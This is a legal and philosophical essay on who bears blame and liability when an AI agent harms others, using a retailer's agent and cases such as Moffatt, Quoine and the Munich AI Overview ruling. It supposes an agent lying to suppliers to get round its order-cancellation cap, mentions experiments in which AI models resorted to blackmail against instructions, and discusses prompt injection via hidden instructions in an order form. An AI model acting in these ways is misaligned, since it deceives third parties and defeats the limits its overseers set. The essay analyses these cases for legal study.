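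Elish found that safety rules can produce the same result. Under certification standards, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. They reacted wrongly and the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Because the autopilot had met its standard, the failure could only be attributed to the crew, even though Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them.

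In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were disabled in self-driving mode. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber is also partly to blame for choosing to test an unsafe system on public roads, as are the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

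Elish argues that the operators in these cases received far more of the blame than their control over events justified, though she doesn't claim they did nothing wrong. The retailer's crumple zone might be an on-call engineer who slept through an alert at 02:11, when waking up would have given her one minute to act. But the public may not always focus on the nearest person. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research by Noh showing that laypeople spread responsibility across the humans and AI systems involved. Danaher warns that rushing to fill a responsibility gap can produce scapegoats.

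### Blaming the company itself

If the employees' small mistakes add up to a serious failure, the retailer is the obvious candidate for blame. The philosopher Christian List defends this view, arguing that a company can be an agent in its own right because we can't explain its behaviour well without attributing goals and beliefs to it. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for holding any agent responsible. The agent must be able to judge right from wrong and act on those judgements, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control its choice. A well-organised company can meet these conditions, because it has procedures for deciding whether a practice is acceptable, and outsiders can challenge its conduct and get a reasoned answer.

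List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that managers who carry out a decision, directors who authorise it and people who design the organisation can all deserve blame for their parts. But their combined blame may be less than the harm seems to warrant, and List argues that blaming the group can make up some of the shortfall. On this view, all of Matthias's premises are true, but the conclusion that nobody is left to blame is false. This is probably the best answer to the problem of many hands, because failing to make anyone responsible for testing is a fault in how the retailer was organised.

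It works less well for harm that nobody could have foreseen. A company has to meet the same conditions as a person, so if no reasonable procedure would have revealed the danger, the company lacked the necessary information too. List himself warns against blaming something merely to fill a gap in responsibility. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does just because no human is. Critics can add that a company feels no guilt, and that a fine may fall on shareholders and employees who had no part in the decision.

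List also questions the premise that the system cannot deserve blame. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet his three conditions, although in 2021 he thought existing systems did not. For high-stakes uses, he would require either that the AI system be capable of moral judgement or that someone else take on its liability. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents are too different for one to be a good model for the other. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. In the retailer's case, blaming the agent would also achieve little, because the agent can't compensate anyone.

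### Would a gap matter?

Two philosophers accept the premises for the sake of argument but question whether the conclusion is a problem. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks the gap is an illusion. As Danaher summarises his argument, if we can trace responsibility for a machine's act to a human, that human is responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand that someone be blamed, and there is no gap, just as there is none when lightning burns down a warehouse.

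Unlike lightning, the retailer's agent replaces a human decision-maker. On List's definition, there is a gap when a harm would have warranted holding someone responsible had a human caused it. A human buyer who cancelled orders because of one unconfirmed report would deserve some blame. If the company can remove that blame by giving the buyer's job to software, something is lost, including part of the incentive to be careful. But if the report was so convincing that a careful buyer would have believed it, the buyer would have been blameless too, so automation creates no gap.

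Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps but thinks some are welcome, particularly in tragic choices, where every option violates a serious moral claim. An example is deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Whoever decides may carry guilt for years and face blame for a problem with no right answer. A machine could decide without suffering, and Danaher thinks we should sometimes let it, without insisting that a human take responsibility. He limits this to reliable systems that take the competing moral claims into account, and he worries that people who delegate too much will lose the ability to make moral choices themselves.

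The danger is that companies will describe ordinary commercial decisions as tragic ones. Danaher discusses what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, in which someone hides their own responsibility behind a machine. Their example is Facebook, which denied responsibility for anti-Semitic advertising on its platform by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. To guard against this, Danaher would require open discussion of whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it. A medical wholesaler's decision about how to divide its last insulin between hospitals might pass that test, but a retailer's decision to protect its profit margin would not.

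### The retailer with a fixed rule, then with an agent

Suppose the retailer had used a fixed rule written by an employee instead of an agent. If the news feed reports a port closure, the software raises prices on the goods affected, cancels the orders and emails the customers. Matthias sees no responsibility gap with software like this, because the programmer controls every line and can explain it. A false report is about the most obvious thing that can go wrong with a news feed, so whoever wrote or approved the rule without requiring a second source deserves blame, provided they had the time and authority to add one. If the work was divided among too many people for any one of them to deserve blame, the retailer itself may still deserve it.

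Suppose instead that the company used an agent and told it to protect profits and keep the shelves full. Nobody wrote a rule about ports, but the answer is the same for most of what happened that night. The managers could foresee that the agent would sometimes act on a false report, and they gave it the power to change 4,000 prices and cancel orders without a limit. They deserve blame for that even if they didn't predict this particular response.

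The answer may change if the retailer was careful. Suppose it required two sources, capped how many orders the agent could cancel and tested the agent for months. Two news services repeat the same false report, and the agent reaches its cap. It then emails the remaining suppliers that the retailer can't pay, and they cancel the orders themselves. A human buyer who did this would clearly be to blame. The agent isn't a fitting target for blame, and its managers took sensible precautions and never imagined this way around the cap. This case comes closest to the responsibility gap that Matthias describes.

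Even here, it matters whether a company must foresee the specific harm or only the kind of harm. In the experiment the Law Commission describes, some AI models resorted to blackmail despite explicit instructions not to. A retailer that knew of such results had reason to expect its agent might break a rule, though not that it would lie to suppliers about money. As companies learn more about how agents misbehave, they can call fewer of these acts unforeseeable, and the gap should shrink.

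### Paying without being to blame

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and he concludes that the maker or user of a learning machine can't justly bear either. That doesn't follow for liability, because the law often makes people pay for harm they don't deserve blame for, as under strict liability. It can do so because they profit from an activity or can best afford to insure against its risks. Danaher suggests social insurance funds that would compensate victims without making any individual liable.

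Payment doesn't replace everything that blame does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may pay its fines and carry on, and that public shaming sometimes works better. But a supplier who has lost an order mainly wants the money, and can usually make a contract claim without showing that anyone at the retailer behaved badly, provided the agent's 02:12 cancellation is treated as an act of the retailer.

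## When the software's acts and knowledge count as the company's

The supplier can usually establish that much easily. Courts and legislatures have long accepted that a message from a company's computer is the company's message, even if nobody there has read it. It is much harder to say what the retailer knew or intended when it cancelled the order, because everyone there was asleep and courts normally look for a company's state of mind in a person.

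### Software as a tool

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. The retailer's human buyer is one. Her orders bind the retailer if it authorised her to place them, or if it led suppliers to believe that it had. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't agree to act for anyone or be held responsible for exceeding its authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

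Treating software as a tool leaves the company with fewer defenses. A company can sometimes disown a deal that an employee had no authority to make, but it cannot use that defense for a deal made by its own software, because the software is not a separate person.

Air Canada tried something like this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the airline's chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite. He bought two tickets for about C$1,630, and the airline refused to refund the difference, although an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

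Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. He awarded C$650.88 in damages.

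The decision is well known but narrow. Rivers found that the airline had carelessly given a customer wrong information, so he did not have to decide whether the chatbot's promise had become part of the contract. The tribunal's rulings also do not bind other courts.

Legislation deals with contracts more directly. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which a national body of lawyers drafted in 1999. Under section 14, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no one knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with a program if they have reason to know that their actions will make it complete the deal. The official comment calls such a program a tool of the person who uses it. It also leaves courts to adapt the Act's definition of these programs if software emerges that can learn from experience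 and rewrite its own instructions.

English law reached a similar result without a statute. In a 2007 case about insurance software, which the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), brokers entered a customer's details and the software issued a policy on terms the insurer had set in advance. The policy bound the insurer even while the insurer was unaware of it, because the insurer had invited brokers to make contracts that way.

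Under these rules, a lack of human review does not prevent a contract. But the rules don't always identify whose contract it is, which can be unclear when one firm builds an agent, a second hosts it and a third uses it. The *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template that the United Nations' trade law commission offers to national legislatures, treats an automated system's action as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on some other method. Under this rule, the 02:12 cancellation is the retailer's action, whoever built the agent. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this rule mostly matches what courts would probably decide anyway.

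### A promise no manager would have made

If the company were bound by every statement its software produced, a misplaced decimal point could ruin it. Contract law has an older protection against such errors, which depends on what the other party knew.

In 2003 a Singapore web shop, Digilandmall, listed laser printers worth nearly S$4,000 for S$66 because of an employee's mistake. Its computer sent automatic confirmations for orders totalling more than 1,600 printers. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled against the buyers in 2005 and later explained that the decision depended on a finding that each buyer actually knew the price was an error. Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew, which includes deliberately ignoring the obvious.

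A company therefore can't cancel a promise just because its managers object to it. Suppose the retailer's agent emails customers at 02:12 offering 40% off a sofa to make up for the delays. No manager would have approved the offer, but shops do discount sofas by 40%, so customers have reason to believe it. If the agent had offered the sofa for €4 and a customer had ordered thirty, the retailer could probably refuse to deliver. The Model Law has a similar rule for automated systems. The other party can't rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

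Moffatt's case resembles that of the 40% sofa. A refund after travel was against Air Canada's policy, but it was not absurd for an airline to offer one to a grieving passenger. Companies may increasingly argue that customers should distrust a chatbot because everybody knows chatbots make things up. Rivers was unsympathetic to a version of this argument, as he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of an airline's website against another.

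### An input planted by an outsider

Someone might have planted the false report about the port so that the retailer's agent would read it. If so, whether the retailer can avoid the consequences depends mainly on who planted it and who relied on the agent's response.

A customer who plants the input himself has the weakest claim. If he hides an instruction in an order form telling the agent to take 90% off, he knows the retailer didn't mean to offer that price, so he can't hold the retailer to it.

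The supplier is in a much better position if a stranger planted the report. It received the cancellation from the system the retailer uses for cancellations, and it could not have known what the agent had read. A human buyer who fell for the same report would also have bound the retailer, and there is no obvious reason to treat the supplier worse because the retailer chose software. If the retailer can find the stranger, it can try to recover its loss from him.

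The retailer has a good defence if the stranger stole a password and sent the emails himself, because they would then be forgeries. Under section 9 of the American Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. In deciding whether it was, a court can consider how well the security procedures worked.

Prompt injection is hard to classify because it resembles both the false report and the forgery. The retailer's own agent sends the email, using permissions the retailer gave it, but the outsider has effectively written it. A supplier would argue that an agent that follows a stranger's instructions is still the retailer's agent. The retailer would answer that the outsider took over the agent as he might have taken over an email account. The supplier's argument seems stronger, at least where the retailer let the agent read untrusted pages and send binding messages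 without a check in between, because only the retailer could have separated those tasks. But a court might well side with the retailer if the attack used a software flaw that nobody knew about.

### Google's own words

Companies also make statements that are not promises. In January 2026 a Munich publisher found that people who typed its name into Google's search box got the suggestion "Betrugsmasche", meaning "scam". Choosing it produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes above the search results. The summary linked the publisher to subscription traps and other shady practices. The software had confused the publisher and a company it owned with unrelated businesses.

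German law distinguishes between those who make an unlawful statement and those who only help to spread it. A search engine has generally been in the second group, liable only if it fails to act after someone tells it about an obvious violation. Google argued that its overviews belonged in that group because they displayed other people's information automatically, and that the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation.

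On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected this and held Google directly responsible. It treated the overview as Google's own content and ordered the company to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court reasoned that the software had written a continuous text in its own words, given readers advice and made connections that appeared in none of its sources, and that an ordinary user would take the result for Google's answer. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds the court's concern that victims of invented claims would otherwise have no legal remedy, because there would often be no third party to sue for making them.

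By the time of the ruling, Google's overview had changed and was telling users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. SKW Schwarz reports that the court did not consider this change enough, because nobody can predict what the software will write and it might produce similar claims again.

The ruling is an interim injunction from a regional court, and Google has said it will appeal. Four days later, a Berlin court held that Google was not using brand names in its own commercial communication when its AI texts mentioned branded perfumes alongside cheaper imitations, because the texts stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to its source. As SKW Schwarz points out, the two decisions are compatible, since one was about trade marks and the other about false allegations, and the Munich text went well beyond its sources. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the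 Algorithm Speaks?*, lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are in line with Munich's. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question. Vetrugno thinks that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output.

This changes less for most companies than it did for Google. The dispute was about a special protection for search engines, and a retailer that emails its customers has never had that protection. If the agent's email falsely said that a named shipping line had gone bankrupt, the retailer would struggle to argue that the statement was someone else's.

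The Munich court also refused to give the overview the full protection that free speech law gives a person's opinion. It said that an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" rather than a conviction that anyone has acquired, according to the translation in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). So the court treated the words as Google's while denying that they expressed what anyone at Google thought. This approach works for legal questions about who made a statement, but it doesn't help decide whether the company knew the statement was false.

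### What the retailer knows at 02:12

Suppose a second message reaches the retailer that night, and this one is true. A supplier writes that a batch of phone chargers can catch fire. The agent reads the email, files it under "supplier correspondence" and sells 60 more chargers before anyone comes to work.

The retailer has received the email. Under section 15 of the American Act, a company can receive an electronic message even if no individual is aware of it. Otherwise, a company could avoid notices by leaving its inbox to software. But receiving a message is different from knowing its contents. Some rules depend only on what the company ought to have known, and for those the email may be enough. Others, including most rules on fraud, require actual knowledge or intent.

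Courts have some freedom to decide whose knowledge counts as a company's. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers bought a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling their employer's board. The law required an investor to disclose such a stake once it knew it had one. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that the managers' knowledge was the company's. Otherwise a company could have avoided the duty by not informing its board. The case shows that attribution can depend on the purpose of the rule, and a similar argument might one day persuade a court to treat information received by a company's software as the company's knowledge. But two people knew about the stake in *Meridian*, while no person has the relevant knowledge in the case of the chargers.

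### Trades at 250 times the market rate

*Quoine* is the best-known case on what a company knows when its software makes a deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing offers on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update that program, so the program stopped making offers. Over the next six days the exchange ran short of offers to buy and sell ether for bitcoin.

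Two traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might not be able to repay, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. By then, that price came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's software had too few prices to work from, so it fell back on a "deep price" of 10 bitcoins per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04.

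The programs made 13 trades around midnight. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoins at the market rate, and received about 3,092 bitcoins. One of the traders on the other side had only about 13.5 bitcoins in its account. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. It argued that the traders had believed they could buy only at prices close to the market price, and that B2C2 must have known this. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. If only people's knowledge at the time of the trades counted, a company that traded by software could never be held to know of the other side's mistake, however obvious, and could keep every windfall.

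The majority avoided this by looking at the programmer. B2C2's software was deterministic, which the court explained as always giving the same output for the same input and doing only what it was programmed to do. The court could therefore trace the trade back to the mind of the person who had set the software up, Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had written almost all of it.

The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The majority extended the period until the contract was made, a change the law firm WongPartnership also highlights in its summary. Without the extension, a programmer could write a program innocently, notice a week later that it was profiting from other people's errors and leave it running without consequence.

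The majority asked whether Boonen had programmed the software knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. The test didn't require him to have foreseen the particular mistake. The evidence favoured him. He had started with a very high deep price and reduced it to 50 and then to 10. He wanted the program to keep running when it had no market data and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. The trial judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. There was also no evidence that anyone at B2C2 had noticed the shortage of offers before midnight, so the trades stood.

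The majority also rejected the defence because it thought the traders had made no mistake about the terms. It reasoned that both sides' programs had worked as designed, and that the traders' mistake was to assume Quoine's exchange would work properly. The result therefore did not depend entirely on the discussion of Boonen's mind, and a later court could depart from that discussion more easily than its prominence suggests.

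### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court sitting as an international judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the majority's test could almost never be met, because Boonen would have needed either to foresee that night's events or to believe in advance that every possible trade at the deep price had to be a mistake. Courts usually judge a mistake by looking at the circumstances in which the deal was made, and neither requirement has much to do with that.

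Mance proposed asking what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought if they had known what was happening at the time. The answer was easy in this case because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them have not agreed to be bound by whatever an obvious malfunction produces.

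The majority called a similar argument from Quoine wholly artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through software, knowing that nobody would review each deal, and had not bargained for a right to take a last look. Supposing that a human checked the trade at midnight would give them a review they had decided to do without.

The majority has a point about certainty. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. When software resells within minutes, letting people undo deals the next morning can leave someone else short. Mance replied that a court could refuse to undo a trade if that would hurt an innocent third party, and that nobody in the case had argued that the resales were an obstacle. He also made Quoine's right to cancel depend on a fundamental error that any reasonable trader would have recognised at once, so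 ordinary bad bargains would stand. His approach seems fairer for trades this extreme, and it avoids having to work out what a programmer was thinking months before.

### When the program is not deterministic

The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the retailer's agent is not deterministic. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the unresolved question of whose mental state should count when such a system makes the contract with no human involved.

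Part of the difficulty is that the court's definition combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. An engineer can often make a language model give the same answer to the same input by switching off the randomness in how it picks words. That would satisfy the first half of the definition. But the model would still fail the second half, because nobody specified what it should do with a report about a port. Boonen's mind was relevant because of that second half.

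An AI agent's programmers also tend to work outside the company that uses it. Boonen was a director of the company whose knowledge was in dispute. The engineers who trained the retailer's model work for a developer that may have thousands of customers and may never have heard of this one, so it would be odd to decide what the retailer knew about chargers by asking what those engineers had in mind. The court could look instead at the retailer's employees who wrote the agent's instructions and set its permissions. But they had less direct control over the result, because they chose a goal and left the agent to work out the steps.

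Other parts of *Quoine* apply better to agents. The parties' programs could make a contract without anyone knowing its terms because the parties had chosen to deal that way, and a company makes the same choice when it uses an agent. But the judges described the parties as content to accept what the programs did within their programmed limits, so a company could still contest an action far outside anything it had allowed.

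The extended period probably becomes more important. A company that runs an agent will usually monitor it, and its monitors can learn things that the designers did not foresee. If the retailer's night engineer sees at 03:00 that the agent is selling the chargers despite a fire warning, and she lets it continue, the court can examine what she knew. A company that monitors its agent closely therefore acquires more knowledge, and so more exposure to liability, than one that never looks. Courts can reduce the advantage of not looking by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge, but that only works if someone suspected there was something to see.

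Mance's test still applies almost unchanged, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts, not on the programmer or the kind of software. But it was designed for obvious mistakes in contracts, and it can't be used to show that a company intended to defraud anyone.

### Finding the company's mind in its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues in *Catching the Corporate Conscience* (2022) that a company's intentions are found in its systems of conduct, policies and practices. She calls this model "systems intentionality". A system is a way of getting something done, so a court can often infer the company's aim from how the system works. On Bant's model, if a bank's procedures charge fees to dead customers year after year, a court can infer the bank's state of mind from those procedures and from how the bank handled complaints, even if no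 single employee meant to charge the fees.

This suits automated responses better than a search for a guilty employee. In the charger case, a court could ask what the retailer had set its agent up to do with supplier email. If the agent read such emails every night and changed orders and prices in response, the retailer was using it to learn things. The retailer would struggle to argue that it had learned through the agent about a late delivery but not about a fire. If the retailer had also told the agent never to pause sales without a manager's approval, and had provided no way to reach a manager at night, that would be some evidence that it was willing to keep selling whatever the warning said.

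The model works less well for a single failure. Suppose the agent had handled 5,000 safety emails correctly and misfiled this one. The retailer's system would then suggest that the company wanted to act on warnings, and Bant's approach would not easily treat the error as intentional. That seems right, but it makes the approach most useful when a pattern has had time to develop. The approach also risks mistaking neglect for purpose, because a poorly designed system can produce results very similar to those of one designed to ignore warnings.

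The High Court of Australia considered a harmful system in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), which the country's consumer regulator brought against a vocational college. Students paid for their courses with government loans, and the college relied on recruiters who had a financial reason to sign up as many students as they could. In 2015 the college dropped two safeguards: calling new students to check that they understood what they had signed up for, and withdrawing students who had not engaged with their course before their debt arose. Enrolments rose, and many people owed money for courses they never took.

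The court unanimously dismissed the college's appeal against a finding that it had acted unconscionably. Some judges, notably James Edelman, were receptive to Bant's model. But the court didn't have to adopt it as the general way to find a company's state of mind, because the consumer law in question applies to a system of conduct and doesn't require proof that the company intended harm. Senior people had also known the risk when they removed the safeguards. The case is good authority that a company can do wrong through the way it designs a system, but it doesn't settle what a company knows when only software has processed the news.

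### Delaware's presumption

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, has a proposal that answers this directly for one new kind of company. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create companies that an AI agent manages. Section 81-103 covers what such a company and its agent know and intend:

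- The agent and the company "are presumed to know a fact" that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training.
- The agent is presumed to have intended any act that it took or directed someone else to take.
- It is also presumed to have intended whatever consequences of that act an ordinarily prudent individual could reasonably have foreseen.

If the retailer were such a company, it would be presumed to know about the chargers from the moment the agent read the email. No one would have to look for a programmer or a pattern to show that it knew. The section would not cover an ordinary retailer that merely uses an agent, although a court elsewhere might find the idea useful.

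The words "can derive" cover a wide range of inferences. If the agent has the supplier's warning and a record of which customers bought from that batch, it can derive who has a dangerous charger, and it seems fair to presume that the company knows this. But a capable model could also derive from scattered shipping data that a supplier is about to fail, or from its training that some obscure regulation applies. People in ordinary companies are not presumed to know everything that a brilliant analyst could work out from their files.

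The draft preserves that distinction for everybody else. A person knows a fact if they have actual knowledge of it, and has only "notice" of it if other facts they know give them reason to know it. For an AI agent, the section counts much of what would be notice as knowledge. This may be deliberate, since an agent can search its records far faster than any employee. But the draft doesn't specify how much effort "can derive" covers, and a model can usually work out more with more computing time.

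A company could probably try to rebut the presumption. The same section uses "presumed" for the agent, but says that people are "deemed" to know what is in public filings, and "deemed" usually allows no argument. The company might show, for example, that the warning was in a damaged attachment that the agent could not open. The company would then have to produce the records and explain how its agent works, which is sensible because an injured customer has access to neither.

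The presumption of intent is more doubtful. The law usually distinguishes foresight from intent, since a careful driver can foresee that she may one day have an accident without intending to have one. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge in a murder trial could not tell the jury that the law presumes people to intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. Delaware's rule would therefore be much easier to defend in civil cases than in criminal ones. Also, the presumption of knowledge names both the agent and the company, but the presumption of intent names only the agent, so a court would still have to attribute the agent's intention to the company. It would probably do so because the agent is the company's manager, but a final version of the rule could easily make this explicit.

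### Can anyone deceive a computer?

The same question arises when a company is the victim of false information. In England, a claimant suing for deceit generally has to show that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, intending the claimant to act on it, and that the claimant did act on it and lost money. If only software read the statement, it is not obvious that anybody was deceived.

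In criminal law, the Fraud Act 2006 provides that a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The civil law relies on cases. In *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007), a broker obtained discounts meant for members of an airline pilots' association by entering the scheme's code for buyers who didn't qualify, and Renault's computer processed the orders. The judge saw no objection in principle to a claim for deceit, provided that the machine would have processed the order differently if it had been given the correct information. The decision was made by a single High Court judge, so other High Court judges are free to disagree.

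A much larger claim failed in October 2025, in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners*. Denmark's tax authority had paid out about £1.4 billion in dividend tax refunds between 2012 and 2015. It told the High Court in London that the applications were fraudulent because the applicants had never owned the shares or received the dividends. Mr Justice Andrew Baker held that the authority had not shown that false statements had misled it in the way the law of deceit requires. He also found that its controls on refund claims barely existed.

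The authority's own staff handled the applications, and the problem was how little they checked before paying. The judgment is therefore not a ruling that nobody can deceive an automated process. It is still a warning for companies that automate their payments, because software can be built to check just as little. A company that pays any claim with the right boxes filled in may find it hard to prove which false statement, if any, caused it to pay.

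The retailer might have a stronger claim against whoever planted the report about the port, if that person meant the retailer's agent to act on it. Under the approach in *FleetPro*, the retailer would need to show that its agent would have behaved differently if it had received a true report. It could run the agent again with the same data but a report that the port was open, to see whether it left the prices unchanged. Since an agent may respond differently each time, the retailer would probably have to repeat the test many times with the version of the software that was running that night.

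## Fault, cause and who pays for the harm

The supplier whose order was cancelled can sue under its contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to determine who bears most AI losses between businesses. Its final statement, published in July as *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026), doesn't bind any court. But a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects it to be highly influential, since judges have decided few cases about harm from AI. Someone without a contract usually has to prove negligence, which is harder.

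### A fire in the flat next door

The retailer's agent went on selling phone chargers after a supplier had warned by email that they could catch fire. Suppose one of the 60 sets a customer's kitchen alight and the fire spreads to the flat next door. The neighbour has never dealt with the retailer. To win in negligence, she has to prove duty, breach and causation, and that damage of this kind was foreseeable.

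Duty of care is the easy part of her claim, because a shop that sells something it ought to know is dangerous generally owes care to the people it might burn. Using software changes little. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the statement, repeats the taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes her patient the same duty whether she reads a scan with AI or by eye. A claimant who has lost only money has a much weaker case, because English and American courts rarely allow a negligence claim against a stranger for purely financial loss. A haulier who lost a day's work when the goods were cancelled at 02:12 would face the same obstacle if a person had cancelled them.

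The lack of human input at run time matters more for breach. If a night manager had read the warning and ignored it, the neighbour could argue that he was careless. Without such a person, she has to show that people were careless in decisions they made months earlier, such as letting the agent file supplier emails without checking them for safety warnings. To show that, she will need a lawyer to get the retailer's internal documents.

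On the other hand, the lack of a reviewer can itself be the breach. The taskforce thinks a professional is likely to be negligent if they don't oversee an AI system's outputs or don't check that the system suits the task. A shop may be held to a lower standard than a doctor or an auditor, but a court would still want to know why a fire warning could not alert anyone.

Causation usually depends on whether the fire would have happened if the retailer had taken care (the "but for" test). The retailer can argue that a tired night manager would have missed the email too, and the experiments on human reviewers give this argument some support. The neighbour can reply that software is easier to test than a person. The taskforce suggests simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. For example, an expert could run the same email through the agent with a better instruction and see whether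 the agent stopped the sales. If the retailer kept no records or deleted them, the court can draw inferences against it.

Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what happened. The statement warned of "liability gaps" where claimants can't prove causation, the Law Gazette reported. To get round this, English courts may ask whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage, as Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* In *Fairchild* (2002), where scientists could not identify the cause of a disease, it was enough that the defendant's carelessness had materially increased the risk. But courts have applied *Fairchild* only to personal injury, so the neighbour couldn't count on it in a claim for her furniture.

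The remaining issue is foreseeability, which companies that use agents are most likely to contest. A company can be liable only if it could have foreseen this kind of harm, but it need not have been able to foresee how the harm came about. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that deployers ought to know agents can cause such harm, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published. On their view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and can't be an excuse. The taskforce is slightly less strict, and thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

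Foreseeability then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the kind of act. A fire from a charger that the supplier had called a fire risk is foreseeable on any description. The agent that lied to suppliers to get round its cap is a harder case, because a court could describe its act as breaking a rule or as lying about money.

A company is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals use knives but generally doesn't pay for stabbings. A retailer whose agent reads untrusted web pages and then cancels orders without a check could easily fall within the exception for misuse the company should have prevented.

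### The price of a second source

American courts often judge breach by comparing costs. The idea goes back to *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that omitting a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose the retailer could have bought a service that confirms every report of a port closure with a second source, at $40,000 a year. False reports set the agent off 0.2 times a year, or once every five years, and each one does $900,000 of damage. The service would stop 80% of them. The harm it prevents in an average year is:

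0.2 × $900,000 × 0.8 = $144,000

The retailer could have prevented $144,000 of harm for $40,000, so leaving out the check looks careless. The estimates would have to be badly wrong to change that conclusion, since the check would roughly pay for itself even if false reports came only once in 18 years.

With the check in place, the remaining harm averages $36,000 a year. A night manager who approves every large response might cost $150,000, and she would prevent only $36,000 of harm even if she caught every false report the check missed. By this test, the retailer can let its agent act all night with no run-time input without being careless, provided it has bought the cheaper safeguard first.

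In court, the two sides would dispute the size of the risk and the cost of the check. At a rate of 0.2 false reports a year, a retailer has about a 67% chance of seeing none in two years, so two clean years would be weak evidence for its claim that the risk is negligible. The check may also cost more than its subscription, because waiting for confirmation when a port really has closed lets competitors buy up the remaining stock. If those delays cost $110,000 a year, the check is no longer worth having.

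The test counts everyone's losses, including those that a company's own budget leaves out. If the retailer bore only $200,000 of each $900,000 loss, the check would save it $32,000 a year, and its finance department would turn the purchase down. Liability for the other $700,000 is supposed to correct this, but it does so only for losses that people can sue over, and the haulier's lost day is probably not one of them.

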